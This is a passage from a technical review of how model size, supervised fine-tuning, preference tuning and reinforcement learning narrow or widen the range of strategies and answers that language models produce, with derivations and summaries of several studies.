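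| Larger compared with smaller models | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, effective semantic diversity | 0.26 | 0.017 |
| Programs, post-trained models only | 0.27 | 0.070 |
| Stories, effective semantic diversity | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Stories, variety without the quality weighting | −0.20 | 0.009 |

The larger models wrote better stories that were slightly more alike, so whether size raises or lowers measured diversity depends on whether the measure includes quality. For programs, measured diversity rose only slightly with size, and the increase was not statistically significant among post-trained models. The increase may come from larger models writing more programs that work, rather than from more variety among the working programs. Shypula and colleagues analysed valid programs separately when they compared types of training, but did not report the same analysis for size.

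They also divided effective semantic diversity by the number of parameters, and found that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, produced different programs most efficiently. This calculation strongly favours small models. The diversity score cannot exceed 1, so a 70B model could be more efficient than a 0.5B model only if the smaller one scored below about 0.007. The result is useful for generating many different programs with a fixed amount of computation, but it does not mean that a small model has a wider range per attempt.

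### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts:

| | Measured | Treatment of bad outputs | Training at different sizes | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues | Actions | Random action replaces an invalid reply | One generation of one family | More buttons tried |
| Mammadli and colleagues | Actions | Both moves in Chicken are valid | Versions differ in some families | Favourite changes, no clear trend in range |
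| Wright and colleagues | Text | False claims count | Analysis allows for version | Fewer different claims |
| Liu and colleagues | Text | Weak answers count for less | Versions differ in some families | Fewer distinct answers, higher quality |
| Shypula and colleagues | Programs and text | Invalid programs and poor stories lose credit | Pairs matched by generation and type of training | Higher effective semantic diversity |

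A single pair of agents can produce most of these results. Suppose a small agent tries ten routes for delivering the parcel, each in 10 per cent of runs, but only those through the hall, kitchen and garden work. A large agent always succeeds, and goes through the hall in 70 per cent of runs, the kitchen in 20 per cent and the garden in 10 per cent.

| | Small agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of strategies, all runs | 10.0 | 2.2 |
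| Effective number, successful runs only | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Different working routes found in three attempts | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Different working routes found in 50 attempts | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The small agent has a far wider range of strategies than the large agent when failed plans count, and its range remains wider when only successful runs count. However, a user who can make only three attempts will find more working strategies with the large agent. With 50 attempts, the two agents are equally useful. Anyone who claims that larger models are "less diverse" therefore needs to specify whether failures count and how many attempts the user has.

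Differences in post-training could also look like an effect of size. A developer may give a small model different examples from a large one, or train it to imitate the large one's answers. Shypula and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing base models separately. The larger base models' stories had higher effective semantic diversity, but they were more alike before the quality weighting (d = −1.21, p = 0.062). The larger base models' programs were more varied on a similarity measure based on embeddings (d = 0.80, p = 0.031). Each comparison uses only six pairs, from two generations of Llama and three prompts, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.031 even if all six pairs differ in the same direction.

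### Why size might narrow or widen the range

Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and therefore concentrate on the likeliest claims about a topic. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, base models should already show the narrowing, and it should be stronger for topics that appear often in the training text. The results for stories written by base models fit this explanation, but those for programs do not.

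Better prediction could also narrow the range without any memorising. A base model learns by reducing its average prediction loss, which has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text itself + the model's prediction error.

Larger models generally predict text more accurately, often because they make better use of the context. Suppose that people in the training text always carry parcels through the garden on dry days and through the hall on wet ones. A small model that doesn't use the references to the weather may predict each route half the time, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a larger model that uses them predicts one route each day, with an entropy of zero. But if people use both routes on dry days, a perfect predictor would also use both. Better prediction should therefore narrow the range of strategies only where the context points to one option.

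Other explanations predict that larger models will use a wider range of strategies. A larger model may be able to carry out more strategies, which fits Shypula and colleagues' results. If skill is the whole explanation, the difference between large and small models should disappear on tasks where every model can complete every strategy when told to. A larger model may also be less inclined to copy its own earlier actions, as in the bandit experiment. The difference due to copying should be absent at the first step and grow as the record of repeated actions gets longer.

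Post-training might affect large and small models differently. A larger model may learn raters' preferences more precisely and so stop using more of the strategies that raters like less. In that case, base models of different sizes would use similar ranges of strategies, and the difference would appear during post-training.

A difference between two models may have nothing to do with size. Granite 8B's risky choices, for example, could be an accident of its training. If so, training another 8B model in the same way, but with the data in a different random order, might change the most frequent move as much as changing the size does.

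### An experiment that would isolate size

None of these five studies both varies size alone and measures how an agent's strategies vary when the same situation recurs. Schmied and colleagues come closest, because they gave the same tasks to three models from one generation of one family. But they mainly measure changes within a single run as its history grows, and models of the same generation can still differ in their training.

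A direct test would use base models of at least four sizes, since the Granite, Gemma and Qwen results show that a trend between two sizes may not continue to the next. Developers would train every size on the same text in the same way, without having small models imitate large ones. They would repeat the training at least three times per size with different random seeds, then apply the same post-training to each model and keep the base versions for comparison. Training several large models from scratch would be very expensive. Repeating only the post-training would be cheaper, but it could not rule out chance effects from pretraining.

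The agents would then face tasks with several known strategies. In some tasks, the strategies would be equally fast, safe and likely to succeed. In others, one would be clearly better. Before the main test, the researchers would tell each model to use each strategy, and they would exclude from the comparison any strategy that some of the models could not carry out.

In the main test, the researchers would keep the prompt, software and sampling settings the same for every model, with top-p set to 1. They would run the test with and without written reasoning, because the size difference in the bandit experiment appeared only when the models used written reasoning. They would classify what the agents did, then report each model's success rate, along with its most common strategy and effective number of strategies for all runs and for successful runs alone.

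Suppose researchers train three models at each of four sizes and run each model 100 times in each of 40 situations. That makes 48,000 runs, but only 12 independently trained models. The margin of error for the effect of size has to reflect the differences between those 12 models. Treating all 48,000 runs as independent evidence about size would make the result look far more certain than it is.

If larger models favoured one strategy only when it was clearly better, their narrower range would reflect better judgement. If they also favoured one when several were equally good and every model could carry them out, they would have lost useful range. If models of the same size differed as much as models of different sizes did, size would not explain the difference between large and small models.

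## Why training can concentrate choice on one strategy

Post-training methods differ in how they change a model's probabilities. For the standard methods, a short calculation gives the strategy distribution that training would produce if it ran to completion. Real training stops earlier and introduces errors, so the results below show the direction in which each method shifts the distribution and what the shift depends on, but not how large the shift will be in a real model.

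### Imitation: matching the examples

In SFT, the loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. Suppose four actions are equally good and the model starts by giving each 25 per cent, for a loss of 1.39 on any of them. If the training data show only one of these actions, the loss falls to 0.69 when the model gives that action 50 per cent, to 0.11 at 90 per cent and to zero at 100 per cent. At that point the entropy of the choice has fallen from ln 4 = 1.39 nats to 0, although nobody judged the other three actions to be worse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) states the general result that, for a model that can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest when the example answer has probability one.

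Several examples of the same situation give a different result. If a share q of the examples show each action, then

average loss = −Σ q ln p = entropy of the examples + Σ q ln(q/p).

The last term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the model does best by copying the proportions in the training examples. With one example of each action, it keeps all 1.39 nats of entropy. SFT can even widen a model's range of strategies if the model starts out narrow and the examples are varied.

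Most training sets show each situation only once, so the range of strategies a model chooses depends heavily on how it generalises. Suppose a training set describes 1,000 houses with one parcel delivery each, half through the hall and half through the garden, and nothing in the descriptions predicts which route was used. A model that learns the overall pattern will use each route half the time in a new house, but a model that memorises its examples will always choose the route it saw for each of the 1,000 houses, even though the training set as a whole is varied.

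If the training examples all favor the same kind of answer, neither kind of model will vary its choices much. Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, one at each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. In each training run, all the example answers came from the same end. The models soon chose that end on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training.

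### Preference tuning: amplifying a majority

Preference tuning rewards answers that raters like, but penalises the model for moving away from where it started. If π₀(a) is the starting probability of option a, π(a) is the new probability and r(a) is the reward, the quantity to maximise is

J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best distribution follows in three steps:

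1. Define a new distribution, π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Substitute it into J, which becomes J = β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π*(a)].
3. The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative and is zero only when π = π*. So J is highest when the model's distribution is π*.

Dividing the result for one option by the result for another removes Z:

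π*(A)/π*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B))/β].

Training multiplies the odds of one run against another by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. The same holds for whole strategies if all runs of the same strategy earn the same reward, because training then multiplies the probability of each of those runs by the same factor.

The rewards come from raters' comparisons. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A is p = 1/(1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)]). This makes the reward gap ln[p/(1 − p)], and the odds become

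π*(A)/π*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this as their two-outcome proposition, which covers both RLHF and DPO. Suppose that the model starts with A and B equally likely, 60 per cent of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the tuned model chooses A about 98 per cent of the time. Its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.09 nats. Other values, again from an even start, give these shares for A:

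| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, and illustrate the effect of such low values with a geometry problem on which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 per cent use another. If only the second technique works, a model that uses it 40 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of trying it at least once in ten attempts. At β = 0.1, the chance falls to about 16 per cent.

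SFT can produce the same odds if developers repeatedly filter a model's own outputs. Suppose that 90 per cent of hall plans and 60 per cent of garden plans pass a quality check. If the model starts by producing equal numbers of each, 60 per cent of the plans that pass are hall plans. The developer then trains the model on the plans that passed, samples new ones from it and filters again. If the model imitates its training data exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a hall plan by 1.5, and they reach 58 to 1 after ten rounds.

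#### Limits of the calculation

Preference tuning can also widen the range if the starting distribution is narrow. If the model begins by choosing A only 2 per cent of the time, tuning with the same raters and the same β raises that to 54 per cent, a much wider range than before. Tuning narrows the range when raters favour what the model already does, or when their preference is strong enough to push a rare option well past 50 per cent.

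*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one. This holds for finite rewards, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter. With 60 per cent of raters preferring A and β = 0.01, B keeps a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷, too low for anyone ever to see the model choose it. If the raters are unanimous, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite and the guarantee fails. Unanimity is common, since a comparison with only one rater is always unanimous. The size of the gap the model then learns depends on when training stops and on how it generalizes from similar comparisons.

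Amplifying a majority may also be right. If A is better and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of noticing, choosing A 98 per cent of the time corrects the raters' mistakes, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues raise this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons and much of the disagreement was probably accidental. The formula treats disagreement caused by error the same as disagreement caused by differing tastes.

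### Raters' taste for typical text

Raters may have preferences that have nothing to do with how well an answer serves its purpose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this "typicality bias" is a major cause of mode collapse. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, and write the reward as

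r(a) = true quality + α ln π₀(a),

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum for preference tuning gives

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

When answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and the starting probabilities are raised to a power greater than 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a split of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31. The options keep their ranking, but the gaps between them grow, as they would at a lower temperature.

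To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and calculated how probable each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's predicted chance of getting the higher helpfulness score was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of α, between 0.46 and 0.49.

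Zhang and colleagues then checked four more datasets with five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. These checks are weaker because they do not control for correctness, and because in one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people. The bias looked stronger when a larger base model supplied the probabilities. That might mean that tuning sharpens larger models more, or only that larger models give higher probabilities to better answers.

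The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters more often prefer the more probable of two equally correct answers. It is weaker evidence of a bias toward probable text itself, since correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may well be more probable.

The size of the effect on a tuned model is also very uncertain, because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are equal only for a one-token answer. In that case, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 1 + 5.7 = 6.7, which would turn a 60 to 40 split into 94 to 6. For a 200-token answer, the power is 1 + 5.7/200, or about 1.03, which would barely change the split.

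Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether raters prefer typical courses of action, which matters for agents. A base model's probabilities reflect wording as well as content, so a plainly worded plan to use the garden may be more typical than a flowery plan to use the hall. If raters reward plain wording, tuning could make all the plans sound alike without changing how often the model chooses each route.

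### Reinforcement learning: when several strategies succeed

RLVR often uses the same penalised objective as preference tuning, but the reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that even perfect training on this objective often fails to produce a properly varied distribution. They count a distribution as properly varied only if every high-reward output has a high probability.

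Training can concentrate choice partly because it turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose that delivering the parcel through the hall earns 1.0, while going through the garden earns 0.9 because it takes slightly longer. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds of choosing the hall over the garden rise by a factor of exp(100), more than 10⁴³. The best distribution under this objective therefore has a single peak, even though both routes deliver the parcel.

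The penalty's weight, β, can also affect which strategy ends up most probable. In one simulation, two good outcomes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the one with the lower reward started out about 6.7 times as probable. The two should end up equally probable when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of the starting odds, which is 0.25/1.9 = 0.13. In the simulation, the more probable outcome did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

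#### Equal rewards preserve the starting imbalance

If two strategies earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds do not change, whatever β is. Suppose a model initially takes the hall in 45 per cent of runs, the garden in 5 per cent and the cellar, which never works, in 50 per cent. With β = 0.1, success multiplies a strategy's weight by exp(10), about 22,000. After training, the model takes the hall in 90 per cent of runs, the garden in 10 per cent and the cellar almost never.

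Its entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.33 nats, entirely because it stops choosing the cellar. Among successful runs, entropy stays at 0.33 nats. So with equal rewards, the optimum doesn't remove any useful range. It keeps the model's original imbalance, and lowering the penalty doesn't help the rarer strategy.

The penalty can measure change by the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, or from the old to the new. The formula for the optimum depends on the direction, but equally rewarded options keep their starting odds either way. Some researchers have blamed the direction for concentrating choice, and many textbooks describe the first as favouring a single peak and the second as favouring a wide spread. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this description holds when a distribution is too simple to fit its target, such as a single bell curve that has to cover two peaks. A language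 model is flexible enough to represent both peaks.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. The formula for the optimum does not explain this, because it predicts that "1" will keep the same lead it started with and that no run will end with "2". Something in the training process must therefore have changed the odds.

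#### The likelier success gains faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change during training. They consider training that simply maximises the average reward, with no penalty. The model has a score z for each outcome, and each outcome's probability is proportional to exp(z). The derivation takes four steps:

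1. Raising outcome i's score slightly makes i more likely and the others less likely. The average reward r̄ changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).
2. Training raises each score in proportion to that rate, so zᵢ grows at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).
3. The log of the odds between A and B is z_A − z_B, so it grows at the rate p_A(r_A − r̄) − p_B(r_B − r̄).
4. If A and B both earn 1 and a share f of runs fail and earn 0, then r̄ = 1 − f, and both brackets equal f. The growth rate is f × (p_A − p_B).

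The model tries A more often, so training reinforces A more often, and A's lead grows even though B is just as good. The growth slows as failures become rare and stops if there are none. The table follows this equation from a start of 30 per cent A, 10 per cent B and 60 per cent failure:

| Failures | A | B | Odds of A to B | Entropy among successes (nats) | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
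| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 | 0.17 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 | 0.07 | 520 |

Almost all the improvement in success rate comes early in training, as does much of the narrowing in the range of strategies. After that, A's lead keeps growing, but much more slowly. A developer who stopped training at a 10 per cent failure rate would keep much more of that range than one who trained until failures had nearly disappeared.

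Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but their equation doesn't show that it always happens. If every strategy already succeeds, f is zero and the odds do not change. If A and B start with equal probability, the equation keeps them equal, although chance differences in sampling can favour either one, which might be how some of the Qwen runs ended up with "2". The derivation also gives each outcome its own score, whereas in a language model a change that favours one strategy may affect the others too. Sinha and colleagues also say that a penalty only softens the collapse, but adding one changes the objective. With a fixed penalty, the best distribution is the one derived above, in which B keeps its starting odds against A.

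They also describe the favourite's lead as irreversible, but the equation implies that it can be reversed slowly. Suppose that A has a 30 per cent share and a reward of 0.9, B has a 5 per cent share and a reward of 1, and the rest fail. The average reward is 0.32, so A's score grows at the rate 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17 and B's at 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.03, and A pulls ahead even though it is the worse strategy. Once failures are rare, the average reward is close to 0.9, so A's score almost stops growing and B starts to catch up. B wins given enough time, but a training run of ordinary length may end long before that.

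An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows where an initial lead might come from. In a small grid world, an agent could reach one goal by 35 different paths and another by seven, and both earned the same reward. If every path were equally likely at the start, the first goal would account for 83 per cent of successes. Training with GRPO, the common form of RLVR, raised that share to nearly 100 per cent, even though the agent had found both goals early on and the training included a bonus for entropy. The agent was not a language model, but the same could happen to one. A strategy that a model can carry out in many slightly different ways may start with a larger share of successes than a strategy that works in only one way.

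### Telling the mechanisms apart

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters, so two models of different sizes that start with the same odds of choosing each strategy and complete the same training should end with the same range of strategies. Size could still matter indirectly, if larger models start with different odds or get closer to the optimum in the same number of steps.

The mechanisms do make different predictions about how a model's odds before a training stage relate to its odds after it. An experimenter could take many situations, each with two equally good strategies, estimate the odds between them before and after, and plot the logarithms of the two against each other:

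- If the model has fully learned its SFT examples, the line should be flat, because the examples determine the new odds and the old ones no longer matter.
- If a penalised reward is the cause, the slope should be 1. A constant preference among raters moves the whole line up or down without tilting it.
- If raters favour typical text, the slope should be greater than 1, because tuning raises the starting odds to a power.
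- If unpenalised reinforcement learning is the cause, the slope should also be greater than 1, and it should be steeper where failures were common and after longer training.

Small samples can also distort this test. Random error in the starting odds flattens the line, and log odds can't be measured for a strategy that never appears in the sample. The test therefore works best with strategies that the model chose reasonably often before training.

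The last two predictions look alike, so separating them requires changing the training itself:

| Mechanism | Stage | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching examples | SFT | Show one action per situation or several | Range follows the variety of the examples |
| Amplifying a majority | Preference tuning | The raters' split, or β | Range falls as the majority grows or β shrinks |
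| Taste for typical text | Preference tuning | Put all plans in standard wording before raters compare them | Less narrowing, if the taste is for wording |
| Reinforcing the likelier success | RLVR with little or no penalty | The starting odds, or the share of failures | The early favourite wins, and wins by more where failures were common |

Dierking and colleagues ran a version of the second experiment in which they reversed the preference labels on 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.

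An older random-number test by janus counts against sharpening by typicality as an explanation. Such sharpening preserves the base model's ranking of equally good options, but the tuned model's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to the base model's. Training on a particular set of examples to imitate could produce such a change, and so could rewards that differed between the numbers.

Developers apply these stages in sequence, and each starts from the distribution that the previous one left. Suppose that SFT leaves a model choosing the hall 60 per cent of the time and the kitchen 40 per cent. Preference tuning with a 60 per cent majority for the hall and β = 0.1 then raises the hall's share to 98.9 per cent, and penalised RLVR with equal rewards keeps it there. If SFT had instead left the kitchen at 98 per cent, the same preference tuning would have produced a nearly even split. With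 the same raters and the same β, preference tuning can therefore narrow or widen a model's range, depending on the distribution that SFT left.

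## Comparing a model before and after each stage of training

The most direct way to measure how a stage of training changes a model's range is to test the versions saved just before and just after it. In the studies that do this, SFT on narrow sets of examples reduces range the most, both in text and in actions. The results for reinforcement learning conflict, and none of these studies measures how preference tuning changes an agent's actions.

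A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Checkpoints from one line of training have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so comparing them avoids most of the problems of comparing a small model with a large one. If researchers also use the same prompts and sampling settings, any difference in the range of strategies should come from the training between the checkpoints.

The prompt has to stay the same across training stages because changing it can alter the range of strategies without any retraining. Sha and colleagues used an automatic search to find a prompt that made Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, play tic-tac-toe better. The model's 200 games against a simple program followed 96 different sequences of moves with the original prompt and six with the new one.

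Using the same temperature for every checkpoint is fair, but the size of the gap between checkpoints depends on the temperature chosen. When Sha and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 and then to 1.3, each step added about eight times as much entropy to the original model's play as to that of a version given further SFT. The drop in entropy from SFT would therefore look smaller at 0.3 than at 1.3, so it is worth testing at more than one temperature.

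### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, and the developers had made the other 12 from it by three routes:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources, with the reasoning removed. DPO and RLVR followed.
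- The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and made six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The 15 tasks included summarising news, solving mathematics problems, writing programs and stories, and discussing contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The main measure was mean embedding distance, which falls as the answers to a prompt become more alike in meaning. For the Think models, the researchers discarded the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

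This table gives the share of the base model's mean distance that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks:

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

The Think line lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety at SFT, and its variety changed little afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38 per cent at SFT, another 23 per cent at DPO and 5 per cent at RLVR. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar answers, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for both finished models.

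Instruct's SFT increased variety, although the model still has 38 per cent less than the base model. This SFT began from a Think model that had already lost 62 per cent, so it raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level. The first round of SFT had reduced variety.

The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these models had not improved much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was right 56 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models scored between 50 and 61 per cent, and the finished Think model scored 93 per cent. RL-Zero training may have preserved the models' range because it had little effect on them overall. One RL-Zero model trained for longer on code is more informative. It solved 66.5 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, on the first attempt, compared with 1.6 per cent for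 the base model. Its correct programs were still almost as varied in structure as the base model's few correct ones (0.58 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

#### Varied wording, similar meaning

Measuring only the variety of wording would not reveal the narrowing in Olmo 3. For stories, the measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the word-sequence measure rose from 0.42 to 0.58 in both finished models.

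Some of that rise may occur only because base models often repeat themselves within a long answer, which lowers the count of distinct sequences even if the answers have little in common. The pattern also reverses for some tasks, such as GSM8K, where the Think model's wording and meaning both became less varied.

The stories improved as they became more alike. A language-model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in about 97 per cent of comparisons.

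### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the variety that training removed came from wrong answers. For six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean distance both for all 16 answers and for only the correct ones. If both figures fall by the same amount, the model's correct answers have become less varied, but if only the first falls, training has removed mistakes.

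On GSM8K, for example, the figures for the base model and the finished Think model were:

| | Base | Think | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.121 |
| Correct answers only | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.085 |

About 70 per cent of the fall (0.085/0.121) therefore remains when only correct answers are counted. The paper's estimate for mathematics is slightly lower, at 57 to 64 per cent. Its other estimates are 83 per cent for instructions with checkable rules, such as a word limit, less than 10 per cent for HumanEval, and 38 per cent for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. For the finished Think model on MBPP, however, the calculation above gives 65 per cent.

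These shares are rough because the two models' correct answers come from different problems. They are roughest for HumanEval, where the base model solved only 14 per cent of the problems in 16 attempts. The variety among its correct programs was therefore measured on a small and probably easy part of the set.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the narrowing did any harm, by taking the most common of each model's 16 answers as its final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent but the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because a model that is already right 93 per cent of the time has little room to improve.

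A fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model both got about 49 per cent right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The extra variety probably explains some of that difference, but voting also helps less when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the most common answer can then easily be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

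### Why the evidence points to training data

The Think and Instruct lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order but lost their variety at different stages, so the methods alone cannot explain the losses. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples. The Think model learned from the answers of only two models, which had related training, while the Instruct model's examples came from more varied sources. This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which SFT makes a model reproduce the spread of its examples.

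However, the study did not vary the number of sources alone. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and included requests to use tools, and the two rounds of SFT started from different models. The researchers state in some places that the data determine how variety is lost, and in others only that the two are correlated. Their design supports only the correlation, and they call for experiments that change the data directly.

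The effect of DPO is just as hard to interpret. It removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct still had, but only 4 of the 38 that Think had. Instruct had more points before DPO, but it also lost a larger proportion of them (37 per cent against 11), and its preference data were different.

If the data are responsible, they seem to have affected when Olmo 3 lost variety more than how much it lost overall. Both finished models kept a little over a third of the base level, but two end points are too few to establish a common floor. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, so small changes, such as the 4-point rise in the Think line at RLVR, may not recur in another run.

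The averages also don't show large changes on individual tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 per cent of the base level, and RLVR then lowered it by 37 per cent of that level.

### Teaching one best move or all of them

Sha and colleagues measured actions and came closer to isolating the effect of the examples. They used ordinary tic-tac-toe and three larger variants with different winning patterns, such as a 5 × 5 game won by placing four marks that form a square. A program can list the best moves in each position (approximately, in the largest game), so the researchers could control which of those moves the model saw in training.

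The experiment started from Qwen3-8B, which the paper calls the "base" model, although its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The results therefore show how additional SFT affects a model that has already been post-trained, but not how much the earlier post-training had narrowed its range of strategies.

For each game, the researchers built four training sets from the same positions, with the same number of examples in each. The sets differed in two ways:

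- Some showed a single best move for each position, and others showed all the best moves. A position with three best moves appeared three times in both, but in the single-move sets all three examples gave the same move.
- Some gave only the move, and others first gave an analysis of every legal move.

The researchers then sampled each model's moves in 200 positions per game, half from the training data and half new, excluding positions where every legal move was equally good.

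Training on a single best move made the model more accurate, especially in positions it had seen, but greatly reduced its action entropy. When the examples included the analysis, entropy in the positions it had seen fell almost to zero, even where several moves were equally good. Training on all the best moves with the analysis produced similar accuracy in those positions and kept substantially more entropy, and it also kept more entropy in new positions. Training on all the best moves without the analysis also kept more entropy than single-move training, but often left the model less accurate.

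This is much stronger evidence about training data than the comparison of Think and Instruct, because the starting model, the positions and the number of examples were all the same. However, the single-move sets always used the first best move on the solver's list, so they taught a consistent way of breaking ties as well as a single answer for each position. A model could learn that rule and apply it to positions it had never seen. If the researchers had picked one of the best moves at random for each position, the model might have kept a wider range of moves in new positions.

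The researchers tested checkpoints from four points in training, which lasted 18 passes through the examples for three of the games and 12 for the largest game. In most cases entropy fell sharply in the first few passes, before the model had become very accurate. The models often ended with less entropy than the maximum their accuracy would allow, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain because of the problems with that maximum described earlier.

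The pattern was similar when the models played whole games against four programs that ranged from random to near-perfect play. The single-move models often had low trajectory entropy even though they were far from perfect players, so their predictability did not come only from finding the best line of play.

### Does written reasoning narrow the range?

Sha and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B usually chose from a narrower range of moves when it reasoned before answering. They compared reasoning with answering directly in 24 cases, covering three versions of the model (the original, the single-move version and the all-moves version), four games, and both familiar and new positions. Reasoning lowered action entropy in 21 cases. In the other three, the model nearly always made the same move either way.

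The original model had the largest drop in entropy, but reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the other games, reasoning made little difference to accuracy or lowered it, so better judgement does not explain most of the drop in entropy.

Karouzos and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They made the Olmo 3 Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They concluded that this restored no diversity on any task, and that the loss must therefore come from what the model had learned.

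The paper's own figures support that conclusion for most of the tasks but not for summarisation:

| | Base | Think, reasoning on | Think, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

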